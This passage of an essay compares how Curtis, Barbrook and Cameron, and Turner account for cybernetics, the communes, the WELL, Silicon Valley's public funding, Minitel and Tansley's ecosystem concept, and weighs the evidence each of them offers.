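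He is also right that talk of self-regulation can hide the people in charge. Anker argues in *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth* that Fuller modelled his plans for managing the planet partly on his time in the navy, and imagined a world without politics in which designers were in charge. A ship has a captain, so it is an odd model for a society without leaders. Turner found something similar in the 1959 American exhibition in Moscow, which grew out of the same wartime hopes for democratic media. Visitors could look at whatever they chose, while a computer answered their questions about America and recorded what they asked.

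### What Barbrook added

"The Californian Ideology" says very little about cybernetics. It traces the hippies' faith in technology to Marshall McLuhan. Barbrook and Cameron don't ask where McLuhan got his, but Turner does. According to his first doctoral student, McLuhan came across Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the summer of 1950 and rejected its mathematics. But Wiener's account of communication in *The Human Use of Human Beings* impressed him deeply. The history in the essay therefore includes some cybernetic influence, through McLuhan, that Barbrook and Cameron don't mention.

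Barbrook filled much of this gap in *Imaginary Futures* (2007). He begins with his childhood visit to the 1964 New York World's Fair, where companies such as IBM exhibited the computerised future. He argues that the American establishment needed a vision of the future to compete with communism, and found one in the information society, with help from McLuhan. He also contrasts Wiener, who refused to do military research after the war, with the mathematician John von Neumann, who embraced it.

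Barbrook's book moves the start of the story from the hippies of 1969 to the Cold War, as Turner had done the year before. But Barbrook is mainly interested in governments and the intellectuals who served them, so he says less about why anyone on a commune would want to read Wiener.

### Five thousand people play Pong

Episode 1 includes an experiment that appears to show order arising without a leader. In 1991 Loren Carpenter, a computer graphics specialist at Pixar, gave each of nearly 5,000 people at a Las Vegas conference a small paddle that was red on one side and green on the other. The conference's entry for Carpenter's *Audience Participation* invited them to "be a pixel". A camera detected the colours, and a computer used the totals to control the video game Pong, in which two bats hit a ball back and forth across a screen.

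Times Higher Education's reviewer understood from the film that nobody had told the audience what the paddles were for. In *Out of Control* (1994), however, Kevin Kelly writes that Carpenter told people on the left of the hall that they controlled the left bat and people on the right that they controlled the right one. Both versions may be partly true. *Alles Spiel* (1994), a description of the system by Loren Carpenter and his wife Rachel, recommends letting a crowd play with the paddles before explaining anything, and then dividing it into teams.

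The game worked by feedback. If green moved the bat up, for example, people who saw the ball heading above their bat showed green. If they all did so, the bat went too far, so a few had to turn back to red. Each person could see the error and help correct it, and together they played rather well. In the film, Carpenter speaks of "an amoeba like effect", which the artist Amy Goodchild quotes in *Pong and Other Card Games*, her recreation of the experiment.

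But everyone on the left side of the audience had the same goal, which the rules of Pong had set before they sat down. If half of them had wanted to lose, the two halves would have cancelled each other out, and the bat would have hovered as if everyone had agreed to keep it there. An average doesn't show whether people agree, and averaging gives them no way to settle an argument. The Carpenters chose their games accordingly, advising that the goal should be simple and the game familiar because large crowds "do not want to listen to a lot of rules".

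Carpenter then gave the crowd a flight simulator, which went worse. One half of the hall controlled the plane's roll and the other its pitch. The plane responded slowly, so people kept correcting mistakes they had already corrected, and it lurched from side to side while they shouted "Green, green, green!" and "More red!" They missed the runway twice. Then, without anyone proposing it, they rolled the plane through a full circle and gave themselves a standing ovation.

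The roll is the best evidence for Kelly's "hive mind", because nobody had set it as a goal. But it took place in a simulator, where the crowd had nothing to lose. The crowd also had some direction, since Carpenter had picked the games, divided the teams and sped up the ball, and everyone was watching one central screen. Kelly acknowledges that the audience, unlike a flock of birds, could see an overview of itself. The Carpenters mention a worry that somebody might use the system to control an excited crowd, though they thought this unlikely and noted that they owned the patent.

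The experiment with the crowd in Las Vegas is much better evidence of what excited people in computing in the 1990s than of how a society could run itself. An essay published by CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona, credits Curtis with tracing the ideas in Kelly's book back through the communes to postwar cybernetics, and he deserves that credit regardless of what the experiment proved.

### Why the communes failed

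People on a commune had to decide what they wanted, as well as how to get it. They had to share out land, money and housework, and some would get less than they hoped. Curtis says the communes' own rules worked against the weak. Members were supposed to deal with each other as free individuals, so the rules forbade alliances. When a strong personality bullied someone, the others could not band together to stop it. The communes broke up within a few years.

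In Turner's account, the communes' trouble came from having too few rules. As many as a million Americans joined communes between 1966 and 1973, and most communes collapsed within about a year. Turner told Alexandre that "instead of rules, they had norms, charisma, cool", and people brought the norms from the suburbs. Men ran the meetings while women baked bread and looked after the children. Few people of colour lived in the communes, though many lived in poverty nearby. Even at USCO, whose motto was "We Are All One", former members remember two "alpha males" struggling for control. The communes that lasted longer had authoritarian leaders or a religious structure.

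Curtis's and Turner's explanations are compatible but different. Curtis's involves a ban on alliances, which is itself a rule, so a commune that enforced one was not left to organise itself. His evidence for the ban comes from former members of particular communes, and it may not hold for most communes. Turner's explanation requires only that a commune had no agreed way to share things out, so it can cover many more cases.

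Bright Green's review objects that Curtis condemns all leaderless organisation on the evidence of groups that had banned politics. Anarchists such as Peter Kropotkin and Murray Bookchin also opposed hierarchy, but they thought hard about power and collective action. The objection is fair, because the film never examines that tradition. But being political does not remove the need for explicit rules. In "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay from the early 1970s, the feminist Jo Freeman described women's liberation groups that had no official leaders and ended up with unofficial ones, usually a circle of friends whom nobody had elected or could remove.

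Turner told R.U. Sirius, the founder of the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000*, in an interview that communities fail if they don't "do politics" explicitly and pay attention to material power. Technoccult quotes both Turner and Sirius, who disagreed. He disliked the alliance between Brand's circle and Newt Gingrich, but he thought the internet had changed more lives than forty years of left-wing opposition had. He may well be right about that, but it doesn't settle how the members of a commune or an online forum should share power.

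### Hermosillo and the WELL

Brand's online forum, the WELL, began when the entrepreneur Larry Brilliant proposed putting the *Whole Earth Catalog* online. Brand told him to build a system for conversation instead. Howard Rheingold found close friendships there, but Carmen Hermosillo, who posted as "humdog", came to a much darker view. Curtis uses her 1994 essay "Pandora's Vox: On Community in Cyberspace" in episode 1.

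Hermosillo had poured out her feelings online until she realised that she had "commodified" herself, or turned herself into a product. Subscribers paid to use a forum, and much of what they paid for was one another's writing. The company that owned the forum sold their confessions as entertainment and paid the writers nothing. She argued that computer networks had moved power and information to companies rather than getting rid of hierarchy.

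Turner studied the WELL in *Where the Counterculture Met the New Economy* (2005) and again in his book. He interviewed or corresponded with many of its members, including Rheingold. He also found that members' friendly exchanges served as a market, but he looked mainly at what members got from each other. A journalist might answer a stranger's question one week and hear about a job the next. Talk of community let both treat the information as a gift. In the book, Turner calls this talk an "ideological cover" that let members "simultaneously recognize and ignore" that they were exchanging things worth money.

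Hermosillo's complaint fits Curtis's argument because the company is the clear winner in it. She was only one disillusioned member, but she was writing from experience, long before social media made her complaint common. Turner better explains why so many people stayed. A freelance writer who paid to use the WELL could both make friends and find work there, and had little reason to separate the two.

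## What does each account say drives change, and how good is its evidence?

Barbrook usually explains a belief by asking who owns things and who paid for them. He told Schneider, for example, that the WELL was a "benevolent dictatorship" that operated like a collective, "but at the end of the day, someone owns the collective". Curtis asks who first had the idea, and Turner asks who introduced the people who had it to people with money.

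### Ideas that trap people

In Curtis's films, a few thinkers have an idea, other people find uses for it, and eventually everyone lives by it without noticing. He told the art journal e-flux that by the time he entered academia, power "flowed through scientific ideas", which people turned into "technocratic dreams". His main example is feedback. In a radio interview, Museo Reina Sofía's *Adam Curtis*, he said this engineering principle had become "almost like a political belief".

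According to a summary of the series that a blogger reposted as *Adam Curtis* (2011), Curtis thinks the damage is that people and their leaders have given up on changing the world. He thinks they have become more like managers who believe their duty is to help the system balance itself.

In episode 3, Curtis suggests why people accepted this idea. According to the BBC's summary of *The Monkey in the Machine and the Machine in the Monkey*, every political dream of a better world seemed to have failed, so people retreated into "machine-fantasies" in which nobody controls their own actions and nobody is to blame. This complicates his theory, because if people lost faith in politics first, the dream of the self-organising network can't be what destroyed that faith. Curtis could reply that the dream and the loss of faith reinforced each other.

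According to The White Review, the journalist Dan Hancox complained that Curtis portrays ordinary people as "without agency or distinction". The London internet designers who puzzled Cameron chose which of *Wired*'s ideas to accept, trusting the magazine about the internet but not about hospitals. A theory of how ideas spread should explain such choices.

### Who paid for Silicon Valley?

Barbrook takes almost the opposite view. "It's not ideology that creates reality," he told Schneider. He called ideology an "epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product of economic life that does little to shape it. For example, he and Cameron taught the students on his master's course to distrust the Californian Ideology, but during the dot-com boom companies lured the students away with "ludicrously large salaries", and Benetton's design college then hired Cameron.

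In "The Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron used the history of computing to show that the free market had not built Silicon Valley. They begin with a British government grant of £17,470, a small fortune in 1834, for Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, which they call the first computer. This is a poor example, because the machine was a mechanical calculator and Babbage never finished it. Their American examples are much better. IBM built its first programmable digital computer after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War, and the defence budget kept subsidising later generations of computers. For its first twenty years, the internet depended almost completely on federal money, channelled through the military and the universities.

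California itself owed a great deal to the government. Public money built the irrigation systems, highways, schools and universities, and Washington spent billions buying planes, missiles, electronics and nuclear bombs from Californian companies. Americans had always had state planning, Barbrook and Cameron wrote, "only they call it the defence budget". When Japanese companies threatened to take over the American microchip market, California's libertarian computer capitalists happily joined a state-sponsored cartel. A footnote in *The Internet Revolution* adds that the German High Command refused Konrad Zuse further funding in 1941, and Barbrook and Cameron think Germany thereby lost its chance to build the first electronic computer.

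Barbrook and Cameron credit amateurs as well as the state. Amateurs who wanted cheap machines of their own invented the personal computer, and students who wanted to play fantasy games over a network wrote an early program for real-time online chat. Barbrook and Cameron call this combination of state, companies and do-it-yourself culture a mixed economy, and say every industrial country has one, whether or not the country admits it.

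This history shows that *Wired* was wrong about where the internet came from, but it doesn't explain why people believed *Wired*. Barbrook and Cameron's explanation is self-interest. They say that owners and well-paid workers in the industry feared that admitting how much public money it had received would mean paying higher taxes for health care, schools and public transport. That's plausible, but they don't quote anyone who reasoned this way. Streeter points out that even if a reform serves businesses, a historian still has to explain why so many other people thought it was legitimate.

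Barbrook's strict view also makes it unclear why he wrote a polemic. In *The Internet Revolution*, he says that he and Cameron were following Marx and Engels, who thought of ideology as a symptom of class rule. They didn't expect to defeat *Wired* by mocking it, because its best argument was that the internet was being built on the West Coast. Barbrook adds that Cameron, a former Trotskyist, knew Lenin's theory that a ruling class governs by imposing its ideas, so revolutionaries must discredit them. Many readers assumed that the essay was trying to do this.

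When Schneider asked what the essay had got wrong, Barbrook said he didn't think it had got anything wrong. But he added that it had left implicit how the collapse of the Soviet Union made the American model seem like the only option. His view is now close to the one Curtis gives in his third episode, since both say people took up the new faith after an older political hope had failed.

### Turner's go-betweens

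Turner agrees with Barbrook that military research money mattered and with Curtis that ideas did. His own theory is about how ideas move from one group of people to another, and two terms from *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* are central to it.

A "network forum" is a place, such as a magazine, a conference or a computer system, where members of separate communities can meet, work together and start to think of themselves as a single community. Turner took the term "legitimacy exchange" from Geoffrey Bowker, a historian of science who had studied the early cyberneticians. In such an exchange, a scientist with an outlandish claim could point to support from another field, and people in that field could point back to him. Both then looked more respectable, even if neither had any new evidence.

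The *Whole Earth Catalog* was a network forum. Engineers, ecologists, artists and people on communes all appeared in its pages, and readers sent in letters and reviews, so people could meet through it as well as find out what to buy. They could also give each other legitimacy. Someone living in a dome in New Mexico might see a Hewlett-Packard calculator a few pages from a deerskin jacket and begin to think of the calculator as a tool for an independent life rather than a product of the corporate world he had left. He could also feel that building his dome made him part of the same enterprise as Fuller and Wiener. The engineer who had helped design the calculator could feel a little less like a company man. Brand had no laboratory or commune of his own, but he became important to both groups because he knew people in each.

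Turner's explanation doesn't require anyone to have been fooled. It also shows how people came to see computers as helpful to the counterculture, which Curtis and "The Californian Ideology" mostly take for granted.

But Turner studied a go-between who succeeded. *Processed World*, the Marxist magazine that Barbrook admired, also connected people around Silicon Valley, but it had far less influence than *Wired*. Economics is surely part of the reason, since plenty of companies wanted to advertise to *Wired*'s readers and few would want to advertise in a magazine that encouraged people to resent their employers. Turner's theory explains how the connections formed, but some of Barbrook's is needed to explain why only certain ones grew.

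### Politics, Minitel and rules

Curtis said he made the series to make people aware of what they had given up and "to try to recapture the optimistic potential of politics to change the world". He explains what won't work more clearly than what would. The blog post *Adam Curtis on Self-organizing systems* (2011) quotes an article he wrote for the Observer about the ecosystem, in which he warned people protesting against spending cuts in Britain that they had adopted "a machine theory" without realising it. He thought their leaderless methods might be very good for organising demonstrations but would never change the world.

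Curtis ended the article with the ants of Biosphere 2, a sealed glasshouse in Arizona that was supposed to sustain itself as a miniature Earth. The ants killed the cockroaches and then, "through collective action", ate their way through the seal. The joke is an odd choice for Curtis, because an ant colony has no commander and is a standard example of a self-organising system.

Barbrook and Cameron had a more definite plan. They wanted Europe to acknowledge its mixed economy and make use of it. Their precedent was Minitel, an online network that France's state telephone company launched in 1981. The company gave a free terminal to anyone who would do without a paper telephone directory. Once enough people had terminals, businesses and community groups could afford to offer services on the network, and millions of people used it to book tickets, flirt and organise politically. Barbrook and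 Cameron wanted the European Union to go further and ensure that every citizen could connect to a fibre-optic network at the lowest possible price. They added that digging up the roads to lay the cables would create jobs.

Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, replied that Barbrook and Cameron didn't understand economics. He said that European governments' attempts to direct technology had nearly all been disasters, and that high taxes had held back Europe's spending on technology and therefore its development. He also ridiculed their fear of a permanent divide between the "information-rich" and the "information-poor", comparing it to complaining in 1948 that some people had televisions and others didn't. He argued that wealthy early buyers pay too much for unreliable machines, and so pay for the development that makes the machines cheap for everyone else.

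Barbrook's later recollections partly support Rossetto. By the early 1990s, computers and modems had become cheap enough for many people in England to go online without a free terminal from the state. Barbrook had been convinced that the technology would come from France, but he writes in *The Internet Revolution*, "How wrong I'd been". He also told Schneider that expanding Minitel across Europe would have been very difficult, because the national telephone monopolies would have had to work together.

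But Minitel succeeded in putting ordinary French people online a decade before most of the world. The internet, which overtook it, also relied on public money. American taxpayers paid for much of its early development, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments. Rossetto explained well how gadgets become cheap, but his argument doesn't show that companies would have paid for the research behind them.

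Barbrook and Cameron also appealed to the skilled workers who would build the new network, whom they called "hi-tech artisans" in Mute and "digital artisans" in later versions. Companies couldn't mechanise this work, so the artisans had unusual control over it. Barbrook and Cameron hoped that they would act as "artist-engineers", in the tradition of the Constructivists of revolutionary Russia, and design a network that included everyone. Their own theory gives little reason to expect this. If interests come first, well-paid designers will probably go where the pay is best, as many of the Westminster students did.

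Turner's remedy is institutions, with the explicit rules and open bargaining that most communes lacked. Barbrook heard something similar from friends who had worked on Linux, the free operating system, though the institution they described was not democratic. They told him that the project would have fallen apart as a pure cooperative, and that it worked better with somebody in the background who had the final say and seldom used it.

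The remedies are compatible because they apply to different problems. Rules might have saved a commune, but building Minitel took a government willing to spend money for years before it saw a return. Spending on that scale needs the kind of politics that Curtis wants back, and he says little about who should practise it or how.

### Archives, bookshelves and films

Turner has the best evidence. He could compare what members of Brand's circle told him decades later with Brand's diaries and the publications, and a historian who doubts his account can read the same documents.

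When Schneider asked Barbrook what data he and Cameron had "beyond *Wired*", he replied that they had been far too busy setting up their course to do their own research in the Bay Area. They relied on the books and magazines on their shelves and on what they could find online. Barbrook had some knowledge of the country, since he had spent the summer of 1981 in California and his father taught American politics. The lack of first-hand research hardly matters for the history of state funding, because other people had already done that research and the footnotes cite it. It matters more when they describe what the virtual class feared and wanted, which they could have found out by asking some of its members.

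Curtis interviewed people and found remarkable footage, but viewers can seldom check his claims. Todd Scarth notes in *Adam Curtis' Spooky Carnival* that the films contain "no references, and no way to follow up most of his ...". Scarth's article is based partly on teaching the films to his history students at the University of Manitoba, and he suggests that an undergraduate who wrote as sweepingly as Curtis would get a poor mark. Even within the films, the narration is often hard to assess because the pictures may neither illustrate nor support it.

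Scarth also finds it ironic that Curtis attacks people who explain the whole world with one simple theory, then arguably offers a new grand theory to replace the one he has discredited. His films typically begin by debunking a popular myth and end with order restored. In *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, one theory about machines has to cover central banking, communes, ecology and genetics.

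Yet Scarth fairly calls Curtis's core approach "fundamentally, even conventionally, historical". Curtis takes a present problem, asks how it came about, goes back to a key moment and tells a story of change over time. The historians he interviews also partly serve as footnotes, since viewers can look up Turner on communes or Anker on ecosystems, and Anker is well worth looking up.

### Tansley's ecosystem

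Episode 2 introduces Arthur Tansley through a dream in which he shot his wife in an African village. He began to read Freud to find out what it meant, and in 1922 he went to Vienna to be analysed by him. Curtis says Tansley became fascinated by an obscure part of Freud's theory, in which bursts of energy flow around networks in the brain as if through electrical circuits. Tansley then made "an extraordinary conceptual leap" and applied this model to the whole of nature. Anker says on camera that Tansley transferred it "one to one, almost".

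In his Observer article, quoted in FoAM's *biology notes*, Curtis added that Tansley believed in a "great universal law of equilibrium", under which minds, nature and human societies all tended towards balance.

Curtis had a reputable source for linking Tansley to Freud. Anker's *The Context of Ecosystem Theory*, a 2002 journal article, describes how Tansley wrote a bestselling book on psychology and used analogies with social psychology to classify vegetation. In 1932 Tansley gave a talk to an Oxford philosophy club about systems of nature, mind and morality, and Anker says its mechanistic approach was "rooted in Freudian psychology".

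Joachim Dagg (2007), in *Arthur G. Tansley's 'New Psychology' and its relation to ecology*, examined the evidence and disagreed. Tansley's psychology book does contain drawings of energy flowing through channels and of ideas connected in a network, but Dagg found that Tansley never used energy or networks in his writing on ecology. Tansley was a botanist who mapped vegetation, and plants don't feed on one another. Animal ecologists worked out food webs, and Raymond Lindeman combined energy with the ecosystem in 1942.

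Dagg also points out that a network model would not have led Tansley to include soil, climate and other physical conditions along with the organisms, which was what made his concept distinctive. Someone who started from a network could just as well have drawn a food web and left out the soil.

Tansley wrote in the conclusion of a 1922 botany textbook for medical students that the "great universal law of equilibrium" governed everything from the planets to "the vagaries of the human mind", so Curtis did not invent it. But Dagg shows that such language was common at the time, largely because of the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, and thinks one mention of the mind does not prove that Tansley took the idea from psychology.

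Dagg agrees with Anker that psychology influenced Tansley, but thinks it made him more cautious about speculation. Psychologists had to study the mind separately, although they knew it was part of a larger whole, and they could not explain how it was connected to the body. Tansley concluded that they should not speculate about the connection unless doing so served a scientific purpose. In 1925 he also had to defend psychoanalysis against critics who called it speculative, and Dagg suggests that this experience led him to keep speculation out of his ecosystem concept. Earlier ecologists had proposed similar concepts but had added a lot of philosophy to them, and nobody uses those concepts now. This is a reasonable guess about Tansley's motives, but Dagg's point about what Tansley did and did not write is much stronger.

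After the broadcast, a reader of Anker's blog asked whether Anker had any proof, such as a letter, that Tansley had projected his model of the mind onto nature. Anker referred him to the first chapter of his book. The reader replied that he had found none there, and that Tansley had left the concept empty for others to fill. Anker then agreed that it was "rather empty" compared with later versions, and that the Odum brothers and others had filled it in. He still defended the link with psychology, saying that Tansley believed the growth of a human being repeats the evolution of nature, and that this explained the analogies Tansley made between human behaviour and ecological change.

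That is much weaker than "one to one, almost". Dagg's paper came out four years before the BBC showed the film, but Curtis presents Anker's version as undisputed.

Curtis adapted the episode's title, "The Use and Abuse of Vegetational Concepts", from the 1935 article in which Tansley introduced the concept of the ecosystem. In it, Tansley attacked John Phillips, a South African ecologist who combined the idea that a plant community is a kind of organism with the philosophy of the statesman Jan Smuts. Tansley called this the "exposition of a creed". Ironically, Curtis makes much the same complaint about Tansley, that he took a philosophy from elsewhere and projected it onto plants.

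The Odums' work supports Curtis's larger claim, that scientists came to describe nature as a machine, even without Tansley's dream. But the evidence counts against the idea that one man made a leap and everyone else followed. Tansley's colleague Roy Clapham suggested the word "ecosystem" at his request. Tansley defined the term, Lindeman added the flow of energy to the concept, and the Odums added the circuits. This history fits Turner's view of how ideas develop better than Curtis's.
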